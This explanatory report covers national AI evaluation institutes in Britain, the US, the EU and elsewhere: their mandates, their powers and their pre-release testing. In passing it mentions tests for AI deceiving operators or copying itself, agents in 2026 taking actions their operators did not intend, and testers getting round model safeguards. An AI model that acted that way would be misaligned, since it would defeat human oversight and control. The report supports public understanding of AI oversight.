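# National AI evaluation bodies: how they are built, and how they test AI close to real use

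## What a public AI evaluation body is and does

A public AI evaluation body is a state organisation whose job includes testing AI models or systems and reporting what it finds. Governments have been setting them up since 2023. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards; and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. All of them have the job of examining AI that others built, but their powers differ. AISI cannot stop a company from releasing anything, while the AI Office can apply sanctions.

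### The basic terms

Suppose a doctor's surgery puts a chat assistant on its website so that patients can book appointments. The assistant runs on a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. A large AI company made the model, which probably also runs inside homework helpers and programming tools. The system is the model together with everything a software supplier has added around it: written instructions (offer appointments, do not diagnose), a link to the surgery's calendar, and a filter that holds back certain replies. The application is that system as used by these patients for this purpose, and it includes the father who types in his daughter's symptoms at midnight because nobody answers the phone.

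*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between model and system in much the same way. The distinction matters because a good result for one may not hold for the other. For example, the model may answer correctly that a fever with a stiff neck is an emergency, but the system's instructions may suppress that answer, or the father may never mention the neck.

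AISI and its closest counterparts put most of their effort into frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Several other terms recur in their work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as several hundred medical exam questions, which lets a tester compare models. Red teaming is a deliberate search for weaknesses; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as covering vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. A red team at the surgery might try to get the assistant to reveal other patients' bookings. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better instructions, extra tools, repeated attempts and more computing time. Without it, a low score may only mean that the tester gave up early. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a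 developer adds to prevent harmful use. Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases a model, while there is still time to change the model or strengthen its safeguards.

### Six functions, rarely all in one place

The first job of a public AI evaluation body is testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for what is now AISI, lists four areas to test: capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as a cyber attack or a chemical weapon; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself. Ministers hoped the tests would work as an early warning, but the institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

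The work also includes research on test methods, because nobody had a settled way to measure most of those things. The founding paper mentions in particular the difficulty that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do. AISI has since published much of its test software for others to use.

Some bodies also write standards. CAISI, for example, works with the rest of NIST on guidelines and voluntary standards for industry. Bodies also advise government, though this advice only occasionally becomes public. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the British minister for AI, reported AISI's measurements of how long a cyber task a frontier model can be relied on to finish. From late 2024 onwards that length had doubled every five months, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. AISI's directors also write to the head of government, as de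 Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Internationally, bodies exchange findings and methods with their counterparts and sometimes test the same model together.

Few of these bodies have enforcement powers. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that the AI Office can demand information from companies and punish breaches of the AI Act, which the institutes in Britain, America, Canada, Japan and Singapore could not do. The AI Office therefore comes closest to performing all the functions of an evaluation body. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), from the think tank CFG, raised the concern that a body that enforces the law against companies will find it harder to win their trust as a research partner. At the other end of the range, Japan's institute announced that it would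 do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on the work of others.

### From a taskforce to a row of institutes

The model for public AI evaluation bodies came from London, where it began with a different purpose. On 24 April 2023, the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for AI infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, to help the country build and adopt the technology. The aims included safety but not independent testing.

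Within five months, the government had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its emphasis had moved to risk. In its first progress report, the taskforce described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced a permanent institute on 26 October, and it opened on 2 November, the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the ministry kept the rest of the taskforce's mission, which was to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen British capabilities. The split had the advantage that the same team would not both promote AI and judge its dangers.

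By the AI Safety Institute's count, twenty-eight countries signed a declaration at Bletchley that AI poses significant risks. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a narrower document, matters more for evaluation bodies. Ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies agreed to it. Under it, developers remain responsible for devising and running safety tests, while governments accept a growing role in ensuring that someone outside the company also evaluates frontier models, before and after release. The document sets out plans and ambitions and does not require any company to hand over a model.

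The United States had announced its own institute the day before. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it in NIST and assigned it to develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. Japan followed in February 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the same ten countries and the EU issued at a second summit in Seoul that May, declared a "shared ambition" to form an international network.

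That autumn, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". They described these as technical bodies inside government, with a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They saw the lack of regulatory powers as partly an advantage, because a small expert body that enforces nothing avoids a lot of procedure and politics. They also thought that being part of the state probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refused could expect stricter measures later.

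Two of the three later changed their names. In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change. But the founding document had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate, so on paper the work did change somewhat.

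The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and used sharper language. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security. Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under another name. CAISI's list of tasks partly supports both views. It kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also gained the tasks of assessing foreign adversaries' AI and guarding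 American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Authentication of AI-generated content is no longer on the list.

So the 2024 description still fits these bodies' powers but fits their purpose less well, because both countries now put security ahead of the broader idea of safety. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House also finalised voluntary tests of the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. The testing framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

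### Why a government would want its own testers

AI companies test their models before release, some of them extensively. The usual reason for wanting outside testing as well is that the companies have a conflict of interest. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that they were competing to build the best models fastest, and that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". Even if nobody cheats, a test involves many small choices, such as how long to keep trying and what counts as a failure, and a company with a launch date has a reason to make each of them in its own favour. The institute's founding paper added that developers' testing followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results.

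Sunak exaggerated a little. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their systems before release, as the taskforce's own progress report records. If conflict of interest were the only problem, independent non-profits might be enough.

They do not have access to classified information, though. To find out whether a chatbot would really help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know where people who try usually fail, and governments classify that knowledge. The British taskforce put the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. The need for classified knowledge is probably the hardest part of the case to answer, but it does not show that a single institute should do all the work. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence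 agencies.

A developer also cannot easily compare models across companies. It can test a rival's model once that model is on sale, but no rival will lend it an unreleased one, and the founding paper noted that competition law and intellectual property limit what firms can tell each other. A public body can act as an intermediary. It can also study questions that no single company has much reason to answer. For example, the AI Security Institute compared models that anyone can download with closed ones on cyber tasks. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This figure gives a government a rough estimate of how long it has before a dangerous ability is available to everyone, without the developer's filters.

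The main argument against government testing is that developers know their own models far better. They trained the models, can look inside them at any time, and have more engineers and computing power than any ministry. A government tester who sees a model briefly, through whatever access the company allows, may miss what it can do. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right." He was not far off, since the ministry employed one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants when Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, arrived that June.

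That shortage did not last, at least in Britain. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, although it pays less than the private sector. Their source for the vulnerabilities is the ministry's own annual report, and it is unclear from the count how many the developers would have found themselves. Still, it is some evidence that a smaller outside team can find vulnerabilities. Few other countries could match those resources, and Variengien and Martinet expected that many governments would be unable to test the newest systems properly because they would have to compete with rich companies for staff.

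The developers' advantage is a good reason for public testers to spend their time on classified threats, comparisons and checking the companies' claims, rather than repeating work that companies do better. But developers still have a conflict of interest when they test their own products, even if they have ten times as many staff as the public testers.

Public testing also has drawbacks. Narayan told Parliament that AISI was itself among the organisations that had reported incidents over the summer of 2026 in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that institutes which work closely with companies may lose their impartiality. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that the plan in Sunak's speech would identify problems without any mechanism to limit the harm, so companies would in practice continue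 to assess themselves. The objection still applies to AISI, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri note has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the goodwill of the firms it tests.

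## Mandates and powers in the UK, the EU and the US

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers over developers that the UK's AISI lacks. The US combines voluntary testing by CAISI with a classified cyber benchmark, which President Trump assigned to security agencies in a June 2026 executive order.

| | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) | CAISI and the security agencies (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decisions by ministers, no statute | The AI Act | Decisions by the Commerce Secretary; Executive Order 14409 for the benchmark |
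| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | European Commission | NIST for CAISI; three departments share the benchmark |
| Tasks | Testing, research, advice to government | Supervising developers, testing where necessary, enforcing the Act | Voluntary standards and unclassified tests; classified cyber tests |
| Risks covered | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, loss of control | "Systemic" risks, plus duties on copyright and documentation | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign AI; the order's benchmark is for cyber only |
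| Powers over developers | None | Can demand information and access, order a withdrawal, impose fines | None to compel a test |
| Who receives the results | Ministers, developers, allied governments, partly the public | The Commission, which can act on them | Federal agencies and developers |
| What it takes to change | A prime minister's decision | New EU legislation | A decision by the Commerce Secretary; a president's signature |

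### AISI and the bills that might give it a legal basis

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the department. AISI then moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Burnham did not need an act of Parliament to do this, and a later prime minister could also shrink, merge or close the institute without one.

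For now the move has brought AISI closer to the top of government. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI development might soon involve few humans or none, citing his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. He also asked AISI to publish its briefing letter to him, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) highlighted AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

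The Cabinet Office, which now runs AISI, also leads the government's effort to promote AI, including AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service. In 2023 ministers split the testing team from the team that looks for uses of AI, but they have never put the two in different ministries. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit that looks for opportunities for growth. Having an adviser who knows the risks is probably useful to that unit, but the arrangement also makes AISI's independence harder to judge from outside.

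No law lists AISI's tasks, so they have to be inferred from what ministers and the institute have said. Narayan told Parliament that the government set it up to understand what advanced AI can do, to work with developers on security before release, and to give government independent evidence. A minister told the Commons that AISI deals with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes debates. The AI Security Institute's own list is longer and includes whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can oversee systems that do not, and how AI might change people's views. Influence on opinion is very different from weapons and fraud, but no statute prevents AISI from studying it or requires it to continue.

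AISI's results go to ministers, the developers concerned and allied governments, and some are made public. They may also inform rules that other bodies enforce. Narayan promised that AISI would supply evidence while the government considers whether its cyber security framework, including a forthcoming statutory code, should cover autonomous AI more fully. Parliament has had more difficulty getting a response from AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained to AISI's director in September that it had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting.

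While the institute still had its old name, press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described ministers' plans for a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with its own management outside the ministry. The bill did not appear. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that the government believed most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the existing regulators for each field. In PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, a parliamentarian complained of having asked when even a consultation would start and getting no date.

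In the autumn of 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against the development of "superintelligent" AI, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual members very rarely do, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it but was looking at narrower measures. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single AI regulator able to enforce its decisions.

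The government proposed its own powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, the government undertook to explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including loss of control. An amendment followed a week later. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Developers are linked to essential services through the supply chain, so if an energy company uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier.

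Smith opposes the clause and may be reading it at its widest. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, finding out how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, and says secondary legislation and consultation are still to come. On either reading, the government would hold the powers. Ministers could ask AISI to do the testing, but that would not give AISI its own legal basis. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

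Other ministers seem unwilling to go much further. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported in December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, because Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. Two months earlier, Narayan had promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government would prefer an international agreement, which it hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027.

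### The AI Office as evaluator and regulator

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The office's powers come from the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act makes the Commission solely responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. The Commission therefore formally decides on fines, although the AI Office does the supervisory work.

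Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the legal definition concerns a significant impact on the EU market and harms that can spread at scale along the value chain, not one country's exposure. National security remains each member state's own responsibility. The definition suits a law written for a common market, though it would seem strange to a British official worried about an attack on one British power station.

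Developers of these models must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers therefore do most of the testing and the AI Office checks it, whereas AISI's main activity is testing models itself. The AI Office may run its own evaluation if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can also bring in outside experts.

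Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and access to a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before a launch, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The office's powers are therefore strongest after release, whereas AISI tries to find problems before release, while the developer can still fix them quietly.

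The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The main change would postpone the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, but not the duties on general-purpose models. The proposal would also have the AI Office supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would otherwise supervise most of these systems. In the doctor's surgery example, a booking assistant from an independent supplier would stay under national supervision, while one from the company that trained the model could come under the AI Office.

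The arrangement is attractive because the results of the office's evaluations go to the body that can act on them. The results may also matter to national regulators, which can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with an investigation. The arrangement is also hard to undo, because changing the Act requires a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the European Parliament and the member states' governments. However, a new Commission could enforce the Act less vigorously without a vote.

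### CAISI and the executive order

CAISI's tasks come from the statement in which the Commerce Secretary renamed it. The U.S. Department of Commerce made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The department's examples of these risks do not include loss of control. CAISI also looks for backdoors in the AI of foreign adversaries, a task with no real equivalent in AISI's published list. The Commerce Secretary could change CAISI's tasks with another announcement, as a minister could change AISI's.

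The executive order was a reaction to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. AISI found that Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Over the next few weeks, one White House adviser suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the administration then planned to sign a milder order on 21 May, withdrew it at the last minute after technology executives objected, and issued a weaker version on 2 June.

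That version is Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3 deals with testing, which it assigned to the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security with a deadline of 60 days. The Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War, was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency. Homeland Security was to act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The three departments had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The order does not name CAISI, which is involved only because Commerce takes part through the director of NIST.

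Under clause (a) the three departments design and maintain a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also need a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order contains no further definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, so readers cannot tell from its text which models are covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

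It is a little unclear who applies the threshold to a particular model. Clause (a) may give the NSA's director that decision too, but clause (b) mentions only "the Federal Government". The difference could matter to a developer, since a technical agency and the White House might disagree about a borderline case.

Clause (b) calls for the departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to find out whether a model still in development is covered. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. It could also help choose these partners, who would get the model early to strengthen their defences. The government may therefore have the model for more than 30 days before the public does, if the partners also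 get some time with it. According to CSIS, the earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

Under clause (c), the disclaimer, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" before anyone develops or releases a model. A company that stays out breaks no rule in the order. But the disclaimer covers only section 3. It does not cancel the government's powers under other laws, and it cannot stop Congress from creating a licensing scheme.

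The framework has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it follows these clauses. CSIS expected the order mainly to bring in more agencies and to change little in what companies do, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI. This seems right about access, but it understates the change for CAISI, which had been the main contact for testing and now has no named role in deciding which models matter most for cyber security.

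The order is also easy to reverse. Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The new order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell how some of the order's tasks would be funded.

### What a president can require without Congress

A US president can tell federal agencies what to test and how. CAISI can sign agreements with willing developers, and any agency can examine a model that is already on sale. It is much harder to make a company hand over a model it has not released.

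A month before the order, Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) looked for a law that would allow it. They considered the Defense Production Act of 1950 the most likely candidate. Title I of the act lets a president make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Title III provides loans and grants for the production of critical goods. Title VII lets the government gather information from industry, for instance by inspecting a firm's books and property, usually to find weak points in supply chains. Biden based the testing requirements in his 2023 order on the act. Ball and Frazier thought this stretched the act too far, because a power to inspect books does not obviously include a power to take a model and run attacks with it. They dismissed two other laws, on economic emergencies and on communications, more quickly.

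One proposal was for a voluntary period of two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that a model would expose the country to serious attacks, it would tell CISA. CISA's director could then judge whether a significant incident was about to happen and, if so, draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and companies prepare. Developers would not have to delay anything. The government would use its own money and staff to help defenders prepare, which it already had the authority to do.

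Later events partly support Ball and Frazier. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. This showed that a president can stop a model without new legislation, at least where existing export law applies. That does not contradict their argument, which was about compulsory vetting, but it leaves the United States in an odd position because the executive has a way to block a model but no clear right to examine it first. A general duty to submit models for testing, with a penalty for refusing, would almost certainly need a statute. The Congressional Research Service lists such proposals, including a 2025 civil rights bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

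### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute, which it has explicitly described as non-regulatory. The argument for this choice is roughly that a tester needs to see things that only the developer can show it, and developers show more to a body that cannot punish them. On this view, the extra knowledge is worth more than the power to punish, so one body should test and another should enforce.

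Testers depend on the developer for unreleased models, internal test results and details of how the safeguards work. They depend on the developer less for models already on sale, and hardly at all for models that anyone can download. The AI Office can also demand what AISI has to ask for. But a formal demand works best when the regulator already knows what to look for. A company could answer every question correctly and never mention odd behaviour that one of its engineers had noticed, because nobody asked about it. It may volunteer that kind of information when the relationship is cooperative.

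It is harder to establish whether developers are more open with a body that has no sanctions. Pralle and colleagues explain how information could reach a regulator in Germany. The new institute begins as a joint unit of two existing authorities, one of which, the Federal Network Agency, also enforces the AI Act. If a developer confidentially told the institute about a weakness, the agency might learn of it and ask the Commission to use its powers against that developer. A company lawyer who saw this risk would advise saying less. German industry groups have asked for a clear separation for that reason.

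This account of incentives is plausible, but it is not evidence of what companies have done, and the industry groups would prefer weaker regulation in any case. Five large developers signed agreements with CAISI, which cannot fine them, and AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This is some evidence that a body without sanctions can obtain valuable access, but it does not show that one with sanctions would obtain less. The AI Office would be the natural comparison, but it has had enforcement powers for only four months, and companies have to deal with it whether they trust it or not.

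Goodwill also appears to have other sources. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that companies have given AISI access to unreleased models under threat, although AISI itself could not punish anyone. Ball and Frazier suggest that companies would cooperate to avoid blame after an attack, and because a voluntary scheme is the most likely way to keep a compulsory one "off the table". They also warn that companies will hold back if agencies cannot keep shared information secure. If they are right, AISI benefits from the possibility of a law even without powers of its own, and Reynolds weakened its position slightly by ruling one out.

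Formal organisational separation may not reassure developers much. CAISI has no enforcement powers, but its mandate includes regular collaboration with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Whether or not CAISI's tests contributed to the June suspension, a developer could reasonably wonder where the results of its tests might go. The NSA raises a further concern, because the Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the access period to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. A company might worry less about a fine than about an intelligence agency discovering a capability and wanting to keep it for itself.

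More concrete evidence supports the case against a body that can only ask for cooperation. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite what companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also does not ensure any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

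One example of such a disagreement came up in a question in the House of Lords. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member claimed that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, that some of these might have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested them. The example is weaker than it sounds, because testers find ways round the safeguards of almost every model, and Anthropic may have fixed the serious ones before launch. But if it had fixed none of them, AISI could only have complained.

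The head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, wants independent evaluation to become a normal requirement before a model goes on sale, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She includes models that anyone can download. Testing these after release is of limited use because the developer cannot recall the copies. Reynolds objects that an American or Chinese company could respond by withholding its models from Britain, which has little bargaining power because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

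Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law on testing frontier models, so something other than a testing law must explain its 7 per cent, perhaps privacy law or the order in which companies enter markets. The AI Act and other European laws could account for some of the EU's additional four points. On these figures, a testing requirement might delay a few releases, but they are not evidence that companies would abandon the British market. Even one missing model could matter a great deal, however, if it was the best available for finding security holes.

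There is a reasonable case for keeping fines and bans away from the people who run the tests, but a much weaker one for letting developers choose whether to give those people access. The committee of MPs listed the missing power to see models and the missing power to stop a release as separate items among its ten gaps in British law, though people who argue for separation often treat them as one question. Parliament could give AISI a right to examine models before release and leave any punishment to a regulator. Developers could no longer refuse access, but they could still talk to AISI's researchers without talking to the body that sets the fine.

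It would then have to decide what AISI may pass on. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the German institute give the regulators only general findings about AI risks, and nothing about any particular developer. That would protect confidential information well, but if the institute found a dangerous flaw in one company's model, the authority with the power to act might not learn which model it was.

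## How other countries have built their bodies, and joint testing

Most countries with an evaluation body built it from existing institutions. France and Germany linked agencies they already had, Singapore and South Korea used research centres, and Canada gives much of its funding to outside researchers. Britain and the United States hired new teams instead. The EU's AI Office is still the only one of these bodies that can compel developers to act.

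| Body | Founded | Legal form | Parent | Main function | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | November 2023 | Unit of a ministry, no statute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, now the Cabinet Office | Tests frontier models, research | None |
| US: CAISI | Announced November 2023 | Unit of a federal agency | NIST | Voluntary tests and standards | None |
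| EU: AI Office | January 2024 | Part of the Commission, powers from the AI Act | European Commission | Supervises developers of general-purpose models | Access, withdrawal orders, fines |
| Japan | February 2024 | Office in a public agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Coordination, guidance on testing | None |
| Singapore | 2022, AI safety role since 2024 | University research centre | Nanyang Technological University | Test methods and tools | None |
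| South Korea | November 2024 | Unit of a public research institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Testing and research | None |
| Canada | November 2024 | Government office with research partners | Industry ministry | Funds and coordinates research | None |
| Kenya | In the network since November 2024 | Government institute | National government | Local tasks, language evaluation | None |
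| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Partnership of four bodies, no legal entity | Defence and security secretariat, enterprise directorate | Tests and security research | None |
| India | January 2025 | Hub with partner institutions | Electronics and IT ministry | Research through universities | None |
| China | February 2025 | Association of research institutions | No single parent | Exchanges with foreign institutes | None |
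| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Unit of a ministry | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing and advice | None |
| Germany | Decided June 2026, opened August 2026 | Joint unit of two agencies, final form undecided | Digital and interior ministries | Assesses frontier models for the government | None |

### What each form gains and loses

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a partnership of four organisations: the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit with expertise in digital regulation (LNE, 2025). According to Indiplomacy, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads INESIA under the prime minister's office, alongside the Directorate General for Enterprise.

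France had experienced testers from the first day. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in fields such as language processing and robotics. But an LNE engineer who tests a model for INESIA still works for LNE, which has other customers and priorities. CFG observed in 2024 that extending an existing institution could allow a broader scope but also brought more bureaucracy.

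Japan's institute is a small coordinating hub in the Information-technology Promotion Agency. CFG described its work as studying how to design and carry out evaluations, researching possible standards and cooperating internationally. A hub is cheap and can stop ministries from issuing contradictory advice, but it depends on others to find out what is wrong with a model. Japan has done somewhat more than its original plan suggested. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan, Britain and Singapore as leaders of an international test of AI agents.

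Singapore gave the job of evaluating AI to the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that had received S$50 million when it opened in 2022. By the autumn of 2024, Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, while the AI Office had yet to appoint a head of its safety unit. South Korea also chose a research institute as host. Researchers at an existing institute can start work without waiting for a new ministry unit to hire them. They are also further from ministers and classified information, which matters more for tests of weapons risks than for language tests, for example.

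Canada's government set aside C$50 million over five years, and its institute supports much of its research through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics. These grants reach specialists who would never take a civil service job. But a professor with a two-year grant cannot set aside other work whenever a company releases a worrying model, so Canada also needs its own team for urgent tests.

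India has a hub in government, with universities and research institutes as its spokes. This structure suits a country with many languages, since one university can work on Hindi and another on Telugu. The hub then has to make sure their results are comparable.

Australia took part in international tests before it announced its own institute. In May 2026 the new institute agreed to work with UK AISI on evaluation practice and to share research findings. Kenya is the only African member of the international network. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but they found no public record of dedicated computing.

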